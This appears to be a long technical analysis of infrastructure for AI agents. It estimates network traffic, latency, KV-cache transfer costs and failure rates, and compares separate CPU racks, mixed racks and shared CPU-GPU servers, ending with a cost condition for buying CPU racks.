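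InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* reports a benchmark that counted the bytes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on three coding tasks with simulated tool results, and the agent resent its whole history with every call. Requests grew from about 2 KB at the start to 38 KB by the tenth call, and the agent sent an average of 176 KB per task. It received 485 KB. InfoQ estimates that a large provider may have a million coding sessions open at its peak. If each sends 176 KB in 40 seconds, together they send

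1,000,000 × 176 KB × 8 bits ÷ 40 s ≈ 35 Gb/s,

and the answers come to about 97 Gb/s. One 100 Gb/s link, which carries that much in each direction, could just about hold all of it.

Those were short tasks, and a 38 KB request is only about 9,500 tokens. In Microsoft's Deep Research, the median context reaches 68,118 tokens by the thirtieth call, as Arya and colleagues found. Suppose, then, that a prompt has 100,000 tokens of 4 bytes each, a rough average for English text. That is 400 KB, or 3.2 megabits, and on a 100 Gb/s link it takes

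3.2 Mb ÷ 100 Gb/s ≈ 0.03 ms.

The network could still handle a whole rack of such agents. At DeepSeek's density, a full Helion rack would hold about 415,000 sandboxes. If each agent resent 100,000 tokens every 10 seconds, the rack would send about 133 Gb/s, or roughly 1 Gb/s for each of its 128 CPUs. That is less than 1% of AMD's unexplained figure of up to 102 Tb/s. Answering that many agents would also take thousands of GPUs, so few operators would see this much text leave one rack.

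Agents that work in teams send text to one another as well. *Where Should Agents Live?* studied such teams spread between central data centers and smaller sites, and *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) puts the energy spent on transmitting their messages at less than 0.25% of the total. The larger cost comes when a model has to read the messages. If *N* agents each start with *p*₀ tokens and send *E* messages of *τ* tokens between them, the models must read

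*N* × *p*₀ + *E* × *τ*

tokens. In an invented team of ten agents with 2,000 tokens each, 90 messages of 500 tokens raise the total from 20,000 to 65,000. The messages themselves amount to 180 KB of text, so most of the extra load is on the GPUs.

Images are larger. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots may send the model a new one after every click. With 50 screenshots of 1 MB each in its history, a prompt would be 50 MB and take 4 ms to send at 100 Gb/s. That is still short compared with the time the model takes to answer.

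### Round trips add up

Latency matters more to an agent than to a chatbot because an agent often cannot make its next call until the previous one has come back. The table shows how much waiting the distance between the agent and the model would add to a task with 580 model calls, assuming they run one after another. The count of 580 comes from the Azure and University of Texas research that Swain covered.

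| Round trip | Where it might apply | Added by 580 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | Between racks in one data center | 0.06 s |
| 1 ms | The same network under load | 0.6 s |
| 5 ms | A data center 500 km away, at best | 2.9 s |
| 100 ms | A distant continent | 58 s |

The first two values are assumptions. The third follows from the speed of light in glass fiber, about 200 km per millisecond, and real routes are slower. The conclusion for a single data center holds even at ten times the assumed delay, which would add little more than half a second to a very long task. By comparison, GPT-5.4 took more than a second on average to produce the first token of each answer in InfoQ's benchmark.

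Software between the agent and the GPUs can add far more delay than the cables. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes this problem in OpenAI's Codex. For each call, OpenAI's servers checked the request, converted the history into tokens and contacted intermediate services before the GPUs could start. Users hardly noticed the delay while the models generated about 65 tokens per second, but GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras hardware, was meant to exceed 1,000.

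A 200-token answer takes 3.1 seconds at 65 tokens per second and 0.2 seconds at 1,000. If every call also had 0.1 seconds of fixed overhead (an invented figure), the overhead would rise from 3% of the wait to a third. As inference gets faster, the routers, security checks and other stops between an operator's racks therefore account for a larger share of the wait, even if the racks stay where they are.

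OpenAI removed some of the stops and kept already converted tokens in memory, which improved the time to first token by nearly 45%. It then introduced a mode based on WebSocket, a standard for keeping a two-way connection open. The server retains the conversation, so the agent sends only what is new. Early users reported that their agents' work sped up by up to 40%.

InfoQ's benchmark credits the new mode with making GPT-5.4's tasks 29% shorter. But the model also sent back 29% less data, so it may simply have written less in those runs. The drop in uploads, from 176 KB to 32 KB per task, is more convincing because it follows directly from sending each piece of history only once.

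Small uploads save the most time over long distances. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, sends about 15 KB first on a new connection and roughly doubles the amount after each round trip. A 400 KB prompt goes out in five batches, and with a 100 ms round trip the last batch leaves 0.4 seconds after the first. An update of 2 to 4 KB fits in the first batch. Within a data center, the same five batches would take well under a millisecond.

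Thomas reports that AMD intends the Helion rack's router to let companies use cloud-hosted models alongside open-source models in the rack. A company's agents might then be a few meters from one model and a thousand kilometers from another, and the router would have to account for the difference in distance.

### Should agents run near their users?

Akamai, which runs servers in many locations close to internet users, argues for a much wider separation. In Akamai's *The Hidden Cost of Centralized AI Inference*, the executive Jon Alexander proposes keeping large models on central GPU clusters and running each user's agent and sandbox on CPUs near that user. The clusters would be hard to keep busy if a company spread them across hundreds of sites, but a sandbox serves one user at a time and can run almost anywhere.

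Alexander says that agents spend up to 90% of their task time off the GPU, mostly on tool calls, and that small delays add up. An extra 100 ms on each of 100 loops adds 10 seconds. Alexander accepts that batch jobs can stay in a central data center, but thinks that people and machines waiting for an answer need something closer.

These are a vendor's claims, and Alexander gives no measurements to support them. The arithmetic is correct, and 90% is at the top of the range in published studies. But much of the time off the GPU is spent running the tool itself. A one-minute test suite will take a minute wherever the CPU is, unless it spends that time fetching data from far away.

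Moving the agent closer to the user moves it farther from the GPUs that run the model. Let *M* be the number of model calls in a task, *U* the number of times the agent has to wait for something near the user, and *d* the round-trip time between the user and the GPUs. Distance adds *U* × *d* to the task if the agent runs beside the GPUs, and *M* × *d* if it runs beside the user. Akamai's arrangement therefore saves time only if *U* is larger than *M*.

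A coding agent with the whole project in its sandbox rarely needs anything from the user's location, so it should run near the GPUs. If it makes 100 model calls and each round trip takes 100 ms, running it near the user would add the 10 seconds that Alexander warns about. Over the same 100 calls, an agent that checks three factory machines, one after another, before each call would spend 30 seconds on round trips if it ran beside the GPUs and 10 seconds if it ran beside the factory. Akamai's case is strongest for agents like this one. Many agents mainly call outside services, which may be near neither the user nor the GPUs.

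*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, put each agent in the same cloud region as the computer it controlled, reused connections, and returned the screenshot in the reply to the request that made the click. An agent that looks at the screen after every action would otherwise be delayed by the distance each time.

### A KV cache is 80,000 times as large as its text

A KV cache stays with the model when the tools run elsewhere. But it has to cross the network if an operator uses disaggregated inference, moves an agent to another GPU server, or uses the CPU rack's memory to store caches that no longer fit beside the GPUs. AMD lists caching among the jobs for its CPU racks but doesn't specify what they would cache.

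With the same cache layout as in the Microsoft 365 estimates (80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit values), the cache for 100,000 tokens is

100,000 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 33 GB.

| What moves | Size | Time at 100 Gb/s | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens of text | 400 KB | 0.03 ms | 0.004 ms |
| 50 screenshots of 1 MB | 50 MB | 4 ms | 0.5 ms |
| KV cache of 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 2.6 s | 0.33 s |

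These times assume the transfer has the whole link and runs at its full rated speed. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) calculates transfer time by dividing the cache size by the bandwidth times an efficiency factor. For the small model Llama2-7B on 25 Gb/s Ethernet, it gives an overhead of up to 0.21 ms per token. With 16-bit values, that is about 80% of the link's rated speed. At the same efficiency, the 33 GB cache would take 3.3 seconds to transfer at 100 Gb/s.

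Large transfers took longer still at Alibaba, where Gao and colleagues timed copies of model weights between a training cluster and an inference cluster. A 27.5 GB model took 14.4 seconds over TCP and a 61 GB model took 29.6 seconds. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards write straight into another machine's memory, the times fell to 5.8 and 9.4 seconds. A 33 GB cache would probably take about 17 seconds over TCP on those links, or 6 with RDMA, if the software handled it like a set of weights.

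Waiting a few seconds to fetch a cache may still be worthwhile, since otherwise the GPU has to process the whole context again. Arya and colleagues estimate that the network must provide at least about 1 gigabyte per second for fetching an uncompressed cache to be faster than recomputing it. That threshold corresponds to a GPU that reads roughly 3,000 tokens per second, which would need 33 seconds to rebuild a 100,000-token cache, compared with 2.6 seconds to fetch one at 100 Gb/s. The advantage of fetching shrinks as GPUs get faster.

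In Arya and colleagues' replay of the busiest hour of Deep Research, compressed caches moved between GPU and host memory at an average of 285 gigabytes per second. If the host memory were in a CPU rack, this traffic would nearly fill three 800 Gb/s links, and uncompressed caches would need twelve. Even if each of that hour's 176,007 model calls had sent 100,000 tokens of text, the prompts would have averaged only 0.16 Gb/s.

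Disaggregated inference creates a similar load between GPUs. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (Ganjihal, 2026) estimates transfers of 1.3 GB per request for a 70-billion-parameter model and more than 100 GB per second for a production service. With the cache layout used here, 1.3 GB holds only about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than many agents carry. Ganjihal proposes sending each layer's part of the cache while the GPU computes the next layer, and projects that this would hide 76 to 100% of the transfer time. The projection comes from a mathematical model because the hardware needed for a full test was not available.

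Poor connections can eliminate the benefit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that split prefill and decode between accelerators in one server with no fast path between them, so every cache had to pass through host memory. After more than six minutes, 30 short requests had still not finished, while the unsplit server handled the same load in seconds. The particular software may have contributed to the delay, but the test shows that two processors in the same server can still have a poor connection.

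This kind of split is awkward for agents because they read much more than they write. The Microsoft applications processed between 52 and 357 tokens of context for each token of output. Moving a cache takes longer as the prompt grows, whereas faster decoding saves more time as the answer grows. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* found that the transfer could take more time than a faster decoding system saved. Reusing the part of the cache that has already arrived would help an agent that stays on the same servers.

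### Switches, network cards and bursts

The network hardware an operator has to buy depends on whether KV caches will cross between the racks. If only text crosses, each CPU in the crowded Helion rack needs about 1 Gb/s, which inexpensive network cards can supply. A CPU rack that also stores KV caches may need the 800 Gb/s cards that AMD (2026) uses to connect Helios racks to one another, and matching switch ports and cables.

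The new rack should connect to Helios through standard equipment. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) reports that every network in a Helios rack uses Ethernet, including the front-end network that links it to other systems and the connections between its GPUs. Agents' prompts would normally arrive through the front end. The article also says that some of AMD's main claims about network performance come from simulations, so buyers would want to test the equipment with their own traffic.

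Average traffic doesn't reliably show how the network will perform when many agents send data at once. If 1,000 agents each sent a 400 KB prompt through the same 100 Gb/s port at the same instant, the last would arrive after 32 ms. With 32,000 agents, it would take a second. A KV cache sent over the same link could also occupy it for 2.6 seconds, delaying prompts further. Operators can give prompts priority over caches or put the two on separate networks, but either option takes work to set up and maintain.

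Starting sandboxes causes a heavier burst of traffic, because each one needs a container image (the files and programs it starts with). In Gao and colleagues' system, downloading these images contributed to delays of hundreds of seconds in starting some sandboxes. If 32,000 sandboxes, the number in one DeepSeek job, each fetched a 1 GB image through links with a total capacity of 800 Gb/s, the downloads would take at least 320 seconds. Keeping copies of common images inside the rack would avoid most of this traffic.

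Sandboxes on host CPUs would fetch the same images, so separation doesn't increase the total image traffic. But it does concentrate that traffic on the CPU rack's links instead of spreading it over many GPU servers.

### Finding the server that holds the cache

When an agent runs on the GPU server that answers its calls, the operator can send each call to that server by default. When the agent runs on a separate CPU rack, the router determines whether each call reaches the server that holds the agent's KV cache.

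In Microsoft's records, a Deep Research session used an average of 4.5 deployments in three regions, and only 45% of sessions kept each of their models on one deployment. Only about 3% of calls moved to another copy of the same model, but cache reuse for those calls fell to 29% when the new copy was in the same region and to 23.5% when it was in another.

Arya and colleagues also calculated how many calls would have to rebuild their context with unlimited memory. The share would be 5.4% if every deployment could use a session's cache, and 20.2% if each had to build its own. Extra memory would not close that gap, and better routing could close only part of it, because some sessions moved to a different model, which could not have used the old cache.

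Microsoft's ordinary chat service didn't show the same pattern, perhaps because its few moves involved unusual sessions. The pattern did appear in an assistant that used a single model, where cache reuse fell from 64.8% to 27.7% after a move to another deployment. Operators should therefore measure cache reuse for their own agents before and after adding a router between the racks.

### Failures halfway through a task

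A long task gives the network many chances to fail. If one call in a thousand fails, and failures are independent, a task with 580 calls has a 44% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁸⁰ ≈ 0.44.

Even at one in ten thousand, the chance is about 6%. The orchestration software therefore has to expect failures and retry.

Before the software on the CPU rack retries anything, it needs a record of which tool calls it started and which ones finished. Repeating a tool call can do damage if the tool has already sent an email or made a payment, whereas repeating a model call only wastes some computation.

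Sending only new text makes it harder to recover from a broken connection. In the fastest version of OpenAI's WebSocket mode, the conversation exists only in the server's memory and is lost if the connection breaks. InfoQ suggests restarting the task from scratch, which would be drastic after 500 calls. Software that keeps its own copy of the history can reconnect and send all 400 KB once, although the GPUs may have to process it again. OpenAI can also store the conversation durably, but that means keeping customers' data on its servers.

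InfoQ reports that OpenAI closes each connection after an hour, so longer tasks need a way to reconnect. It also describes a limit of one response at a time per connection, but OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* now allows several conversations to run in parallel on one connection. This reduces the number of connections a CPU rack has to maintain, though one broken connection can then interrupt several agents.

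A fault in a large GPU system can interrupt many agents at once. AMD's Soni Jiandani said in SiliconANGLE's *Co-design networking powers AMD Helios rack-scale AI* (2026) that "the failure domain is dozens of GPUs acting as one". If a 72-GPU Helios rack were answering 32 agents per GPU, losing the whole rack would interrupt 2,304 model calls. Resending 100,000 tokens for each call would put less than 1 GB of text on the network, but the remaining GPUs would have to process 230 million tokens again.

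Separation helps when a GPU server fails, because the agent's files and history survive on the CPU rack and the agent can continue with another copy of the model. If the tools run on the GPU server's own CPUs, the operator can lose the files and history along with the server.

### Monitoring two systems

When agents' tools run on separate racks from the model, the operator may not be able to tell whether a minute's delay came from a test suite, a queue for the GPUs or a congested link, because one system records the tools and another records the model. Park and colleagues had this problem with an eight-hour record from a commercial service. It contained request lengths from ten model servers and once-a-minute readings from 100 sandboxes, with no way to match events in one set to events in the other. They had to recreate the agents' behavior in controlled experiments to find out where the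 time went.

Once-a-minute readings are far too coarse for calls that take seconds. The tool calls that Park and colleagues measured also varied in length by several orders of magnitude, so an average would hide the slow ones. An operator needs to record when every call starts and ends on both racks, with a shared identifier to link the two records.

The operator can measure the time lost between the two racks without comparing their clocks, which may differ by more than the 0.1 ms that a message is supposed to take. The CPU rack measures the time from sending a prompt to receiving the complete answer, the GPU system measures how long the prompt spent inside it, and the difference is the time lost between them. Long-lived WebSocket connections link agents to models faster than ordinary web requests do, but they are harder to inspect when something goes wrong. InfoQ notes that standard tools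 can log and replay ordinary web requests, while WebSocket connections need specialized ones.

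## Is it better to keep CPUs and GPUs together?

Keeping CPUs and GPUs in one server is usually simpler for agents whose tools need little CPU capacity, because the server's own cores can handle the work. Heavier tools can need more CPU capacity than a GPU server has, and the operator then needs CPUs elsewhere. Some of the strongest evidence for sharing a server comes from researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, who got far more work out of GPU servers by managing them better.

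### 580 model calls and 552 tool calls

For that research, Yang and colleagues combined usage records from Azure with tests of open-source agents. Swain reports that a typical production request moved back and forth between model calls, searches for a suitable tool, tool execution and orchestration. In a controlled test with the agent framework CORAL, one task led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls.

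The CORAL task's near-even split between model calls and tool runs is normal for coding agents. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, which analyzes GitHub Copilot records from June 2026, also finds about one tool run for each model call. Its 13 million sessions contain 761 million model calls, or about 59 each, but the CORAL task made roughly ten times that many.

On the Azure servers, host CPUs were lightly used for long periods, then became very busy when tools ran. Some GPUs were full while others were idle, depending on the mix of agents. Both kinds of chip were underused on average, but either could briefly delay a task.

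To see how both can be true, suppose a server's CPU is 5% busy for 50 seconds of every minute and fully busy for the other 10, when it runs tests. Its average utilization is about 21%. A planner who saw only that figure might remove half the cores, and the tests would then take up to 20 seconds instead of 10. The researchers therefore argue against giving agents a fixed share of each processor.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, drew a similar lesson for buyers from the study. Gogia told Swain that tools took at least as long as inference in more than 27% of requests, and that average utilization is now a misleading measure for planning data centers. By the same figure, the model took longer in most requests. Gogia advised buyers to "procure the workflow, not the box", which would mean measuring their own agents and working on scheduling before choosing hardware. That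 advice favors neither separate racks nor shared servers.

### How Agora shares a server

Yang and colleagues propose Agora, a server design that changes how a server divides its processors and memory among agents. *Ready Cohorts* (Chen, 2026) describes Agora as a prototype.

Agora lends idle host cores to other work. While a coding agent waits for the model, the cores that would run its tests could process a batch of log files. When the tests start, Agora has to give the cores back quickly, or the agent's user will have to wait while they finish processing the logs.

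Agora also places more agents on each GPU than the GPU's memory can hold at once. It moves a paused agent's state out to make room for an active one. Reloading that state takes time, so Agora predicts which agent will run next and starts loading its state early (prefetching). If the state is mainly a KV cache, there is often enough time for this. Microsoft's median Deep Research cache would take about 0.4 seconds to load over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link, far less than the median tool pause of 7.5 seconds.

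Finally, Agora groups the host cores by role. One group schedules work, another runs the agents' orchestration and a third runs their tools, so a burst of tests does not interrupt the scheduler. Agora also tries to run related work on cores close to the data it uses, because spreading an agent's steps across the whole processor would slow them down.

Swain reports that host CPU utilization rose by about 30%. Under low load, the outside work on borrowed cores ran at about 95% of its speed when run alone. Packing agents more tightly freed about a third of the GPUs. Generation throughput rose by 82%, and tail latency, the delay for the slowest requests, fell by a factor of 2.5.

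Swain's article gives a clear baseline only for the 95% figure. The other figures presumably compare Agora with the same servers under ordinary management. The 30% increase in host CPU use could be relative or in percentage points. If the CPUs were 20% busy before, a relative increase would bring them to 26%, while an increase of 30 percentage points would bring them to 50%. If two GPUs do the work of three, each does 50% more, not 82% more, so the two GPU figures probably come from different tests.

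### The costs of sharing

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* points out that lending idle cores mainly raises CPU utilization without speeding up the agent's own tools, and that it helps only operators with other useful work to run. A cloud company like Microsoft always has such work, but a smaller company with one GPU server may not.

Agents on the same processor also slow one another down. When Chang and colleagues ran eight Codex sandboxes at once, the work took 1.22 times as long on average with all 128 cores shared as with 16 cores reserved for each sandbox. Brown University's sensitivity study found the same tendency on a desktop processor, where agents finished sooner with a core each than when the operating system spread them across all the cores.

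That interference can also happen on a separate CPU rack, which puts many sandboxes on each processor. At DeepSeek's density of almost 13 sandboxes per core, reserving 16 cores for each one would be impossible. A separate rack keeps the tools from interfering with the inference software, but they can still interfere with one another.

Running too many agents in too little memory can make tasks fail as well as slow them down. In tests by *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that let agents start freely ran out of memory, and some tasks failed or timed out and had to restart. A conservative fixed limit avoided this but often left memory unused. TenonAgent did best by adjusting the number of running agents to the memory they needed at the time, although its advantage shrank when memory was plentiful. Agora's gains therefore depend on similar control over how many agents run at once, and an operator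 who simply doubled the number of agents per GPU server could lose throughput.

Sharing a processor well also saves time on much smaller machines. *EdgeAgent* (2026) describes tests with three agents on a computer whose CPU and GPU use the same memory. When each agent held the processor until its tool finished, one of them stalled the machine for 53 seconds. Letting another agent run during such waits cut the total time from 286 seconds to 238 (17%) without extra hardware.

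### Would Agora work with separate racks?

The study by Yang and colleagues supports AMD's complaint that ordinary GPU servers suit agents badly, but they propose a better shared server rather than a separate CPU rack. None of the results that Swain reports compares the two designs, so it is unclear which works better.

Some of Agora's methods would work with either placement. An operator could move the tools to a Helion rack and still put more agents on each GPU, provided the GPU servers had enough host memory for the paused agents' state. Sharing each GPU among more agents is probably the most valuable part of the design because it saves GPUs, but those savings aren't a reason for or against separation.

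Lending out idle cores makes more sense when the tools and GPUs share a server than when they are split. If an operator moves the tools to a separate CPU rack but keeps the same host CPUs, even more host cores will sit idle. Agora could lend those cores to outside work with less risk, since no test suite would suddenly need them back. But the operator would then have bought a second rack of CPUs while renting out host cores it already had.

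Grouping cores by role supports AMD's point that running tools and feeding GPUs are different jobs. Agora shows that an operator can separate the two jobs inside one processor, without separate servers. This separation is sufficient as long as the processor has enough cores for both.

When a server doesn't have enough CPU cores, better management can't supply more, as the stranded-capacity model showed. The largest installations may need far more cores than their servers can hold. The Brown study mentions SwarmX, an agent scheduler that its developers evaluated on nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. At that ratio, an eight-GPU server would need about 8,000 host cores, while two of AMD's largest CPUs have 512 in total. Some of the million cores may have been doing other work, but even a tenth of the ratio would require about 800 cores per server, still more than the two CPUs have.

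### Does a second rack add too much latency?

Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI Is Changing Data Center Architectures* presents the opposite argument to AMD's. Sathishkumar Balasubramanian, head of products at Siemens EDA, says data centers used to keep CPUs and GPUs in different racks, which caused "too much latency" because everything needed access to the memory that held the data. In this account, chip companies are now putting both in one rack, or even on one piece of silicon with shared memory.

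Antonio Costa of Synopsys says in the same article that delays matter more for agents than for training. In training, the CPU mostly sends data to the GPUs in one direction, so bandwidth matters more than latency. An agent's CPU reads a file, queries the model, acts on the output and queries it again, so each delay holds up the next step. Costa says some customers designing chips for agents want about 100 lanes of PCIe, the standard connection between a server's components, compared with 16 for training.

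Neither executive quantifies the delay. Siemens EDA and Synopsys both sell tools for designing and testing complicated chips, so they benefit when customers integrate more on each chip.

Their argument holds for data that the two processors exchange constantly. While a model generates text, the host CPU is involved in every decoding step. At 1,000 tokens per second, each step takes 1 ms, so one 0.1 ms round trip to another rack would make it 10% longer. But separation keeps the host CPUs with the GPUs and moves only the tools and orchestration, which communicate with the model once per call rather than once per token.

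Chen measured how long a crossing takes when a CPU and GPU share a server. The GPU made 32 small decisions in a row and returned each one to the CPU, which then started the next step. The sequence took 467 to 625 microseconds on four GPUs, or about 15 to 20 microseconds per decision. At that rate, 580 crossings take about 0.01 seconds. The earlier estimate for separate racks was 0.06 seconds, and no user would notice the difference.

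Running some of the orchestration on the GPU itself would put the two closest together. In Chen's tests, keeping orchestration decisions on the GPU made the sequence 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. But a GPU is efficient only when it processes many similar decisions at once, and agents rarely reach the same point together. Chen simulated customer-service agents and looked for groups of at least 256 matching decisions that could start within 50 milliseconds. A perfect scheduler could have grouped 43% of decisions with 100,000 active sessions, but none with 10,000. Most operators will therefore keep orchestration on CPUs.

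Latency is a stronger reason to keep memory near the GPUs than to keep tools there. The network calculations showed that storing KV caches in the CPU rack would cause a noticeable delay, and Balasubramanian's objection applies to that use of Helion.

### Nvidia's fast cores and AMD's many cores

Nvidia's *Which server CPUs can run agent tool execution and latency-sensitive inference orchestration* (2026) recommends running both jobs on the same server with its Vera CPU, citing Vera's fast direct link to Nvidia's GPUs. The recommendation is conditional on buyers isolating the workloads, tying them to particular cores and leaving spare capacity. These conditions are sensible, but by setting them Nvidia concedes that tools can disturb inference, and spare capacity means paying for idle cores.

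Nvidia's current racks have more CPU capacity for tools than AMD's. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 36 Vera CPUs with 88 cores each for 72 GPUs, or 44 cores per GPU. Helios has 24 cores per GPU if it uses AMD's 96-core chip. If an operator reserves four to eight cores per GPU for inference, Nvidia's rack has 36 to 40 per GPU left for tools. By the earlier estimates, that is easily enough for coding tools (about 12 cores per GPU) but not for heavy document retrieval (about 72).

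Nvidia also wants operators to use one type of CPU everywhere. It analyzed 163,594 agent sessions, found that more than 97% followed a unique path, and concluded that operators can't match specialized CPUs to such varied work. It adds that agents spend most of their time on a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so a user gains more from a fast core than from many cores. Its example is a 33-minute Claude Code session in which subagents sometimes work in parallel but the main agent proceeds step by step.

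The point about sequential steps is sound. The 97% figure is less persuasive, because a unique path doesn't necessarily mean unusual CPU needs. If one agent runs the same tests 40 times and another runs them 41 times, their paths differ but their CPU needs are nearly the same. Operators also plan for thousands of sessions at once, and Choi and colleagues measured large differences between kinds of agent even though individual runs varied.

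Nvidia claims that a Vera core is up to 1.5 times as fast as a core in AMD's Venice on four kinds of work, including compiling code and running Python. Nvidia measured Vera's performance but estimated Venice's on each kind of work, using an overall benchmark score for Venice and the pattern of results from AMD's previous generation.

Even a core 1.5 times as fast would shorten a task by only about 4 to 8% if the agent spends half its time waiting for the model. By the earlier estimate from the Brown study, a faster core speeds up only about 24 to 47% of the time not spent waiting. Running that portion 1.5 times as fast cuts it by a third, which reduces the time outside the model by 8 to 16% and the whole task by half as much.

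That estimate may understate Vera's performance, because a new core design can improve more than clock speed. The Brown team's profiling suggested that delays in the processor's caches, its small stores of fast memory, could account for 18% of clock ticks, and limited memory bandwidth for 6%. Vera also has more memory bandwidth per core. By NAND Research's figures, it has 1.2 terabytes per second for 88 cores, or 13.6 gigabytes per second each. AMD's largest Venice chip has 16 memory channels at 12.8 billion transfers per second, which comes to about 1.6 terabytes per second for 256 cores, or 6.4 gigabytes per second each.

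AMD responds that, by its own estimate, its design has 2.08 times as many cores per rack as Vera at the same power. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) notes that every headline benchmark at AMD's July launch came from AMD's own labs. NAND Research also thinks the better design depends on whether an agent needs many threads or a quick response from a single thread.

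The two companies' claims can both be true. If each Vera core were 1.5 times as fast, AMD's rack would still do

2.08 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.4

times as much work, provided that every core was busy. Vera would finish each agent's tools sooner. A company whose developers sit waiting for one agent each has reason to prefer fast cores, and one that runs thousands of agents overnight has reason to prefer many.

AMD accepts part of Nvidia's argument for using Nvidia's host CPUs. AMD's *Agentic AI Isn't One Workload, It's an End-to-End Workflow* recommends high per-core speed for feeding GPUs, sometimes with fewer cores than buyers expect, and higher core counts for agents' workflows. The companies disagree about whether operators should buy one kind of CPU or two. Either choice leaves open where to put the CPUs, since Nvidia also sells Vera by itself and an operator could fill a separate rack with it.

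AMD seems unlikely to be the only company offering separate CPU racks. Arm reports that a liquid-cooled Supermicro rack can hold up to 336 of its new CPUs. The rack is double width, so two Helion racks with 256 CPUs would take up about the same floor space. Arm also estimates up to twice the performance of comparable racks based on x86, the design Intel and AMD use, though this estimate is as self-interested as the others.

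### Agents whose tools run on GPUs

Adding CPUs does little to help an agent whose tools are AI models. *AgentWeave* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied four such applications, including one that searches a collection of documents. In that application, all three models run on GPUs. One converts documents into lists of numbers for searching, another ranks the results, and a language model writes the answer.

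Operators often give each model its own GPUs. The paper calls this "disaggregated", but the term here doesn't refer to putting CPUs in separate racks. A GPU with a fast model then has to wait for one with a slow model. Suppose one step takes 3 seconds and the next takes 1 second, each on its own GPU. The pair finishes one request every 3 seconds, and the second GPU is idle two thirds of the time. If both GPUs could share each step perfectly, a request would take (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 seconds, and throughput would rise by half.

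AgentWeave therefore puts every model on every GPU. This creates a different delay, because a short request has to wait for any long request in the same batch. The system reduces this delay by cutting long requests into pieces, such as by processing a large set of documents a few at a time, so that short requests can finish in between. Smaller pieces shorten the wait but add overhead, so a scheduler sets the size that best balances the two.

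On two to four Nvidia A100 GPUs, AgentWeave completed 1.28 to 1.81 times as many requests as systems with separate GPUs for each model, and it cut average delays by more than half. For the document-search application, it completed 1.33 times as many. Splitting up requests increased throughput by about 19% at high load, so putting the models on the same GPUs probably added only about 12%.

These gains don't show that CPUs and GPUs belong together. AgentWeave can fill an idle GPU because any GPU can run any of the models, but an idle GPU can't run a compiler for a busy CPU. Guo and colleagues say the system is for private, single-server installations with several GPU-heavy steps, not for agents whose tools depend mainly on CPUs or outside services.

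Their measurements do show when a CPU rack would be a poor purchase. In a version of the document search that uses a ready-made index, writing the answer took 65.7% of the time and ranking took 24.2%. Everything else, including the search, took about 10%, so faster CPUs could cut a request's time by at most that much. Raj and colleagues' retrieval agent, by contrast, spent up to 90% of its time searching on a CPU. Whether a document-search agent needs more CPUs or more GPUs can therefore depend on how its developers built the search.

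### Three places to run the tools

An operator can run agents' tools in a separate CPU rack, on CPU servers in the same rack as the GPUs, or on the GPU servers' own host CPUs. Helion's all-in-one version is an example of the second option, while Agora and Nvidia's same-server advice fall under the third.

| | Separate racks | One mixed rack | One shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | The operator can add CPUs or GPUs independently | The rack's space and power limit the mix | The number of host cores sets the limit, but other work can borrow idle ones |
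| Latency per round trip | Perhaps 0.1 ms, plus any delay in the router | Slightly less, with no wider network to cross | Tens of microseconds |
| Isolation of agents' code | Code runs on machines without GPUs or models | Equally good if CPU and GPU servers stay separate | Code runs beside the inference software, so the sandbox has to hold |
| Ease of operation | Two systems, with a router and shared monitoring | One system to install, sometimes with a fixed design | Fewest machines, but tools and inference compete for cores |

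For security, separating servers matters more than separating racks. If an agent's code escapes its sandbox on a server that also runs the model, it may reach the model or other customers' prompts. On a separate CPU server, the escaped code would still have to cross the network to reach them, whether or not the GPUs are in the same rack. Balasubramanian argues in Semiconductor Engineering for access controls and monitors in the hardware as well, because agents may try to run untrusted code. A CPU rack would need them too, since one customer's agent could still reach another customer's files there.

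A mixed rack can be easy to run because the vendor has already chosen the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. NAND Research says Helios's fixed set of 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs simplifies planning but commits the buyer to AMD's choices about power, cooling and networking. The fixed ratio becomes a problem when the agents change. A company that switches from coding agents to heavy document retrieval might need six times as many CPU cores per GPU, and few racks have room for them.

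Operators can also use both placements, running light agents on the host CPUs and heavy ones on a CPU rack. Splitting one agent's tools between the two is harder. If the coding agent edited the date-checking function on a GPU server and ran the tests on a CPU rack, it would have to copy each change to the rack before testing it, and both machines would need matching copies of the whole project.

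## When would the savings outweigh the added cost?

Separation saves money if it raises the GPUs' useful output by a larger percentage than it raises spending. GPU racks are so expensive that even a small gain in output can pay for several CPUs, if somebody wants the extra output.

Let *S* be what an operator already spends on its GPU system and *A* the added spending on CPU racks, network equipment, electricity, software and staff. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be GPU utilization before and after, counting only useful work. The cost of a unit of work is proportional to *S* ÷ *u*₀ before the change and to (*S* + *A*) ÷ *u*₁ after it, so it falls only if

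*A* ÷ *S* < *u*₁ ÷ *u*₀ − 1.

*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. Raising utilization from 50% to 60% would produce 20% more work, which would justify spending at most $1.0 million to $1.1 million more per rack. Raising it to only 52% would justify about $0.2 million. These utilization figures are hypothetical, and the price of Helion is unknown.

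The price of Helios is also uncertain. TechRadar valued an earlier version, shown at the 2025 Open Compute Project summit, at roughly $3 million. At that price, the two budgets would fall to $0.6 million and $0.12 million.

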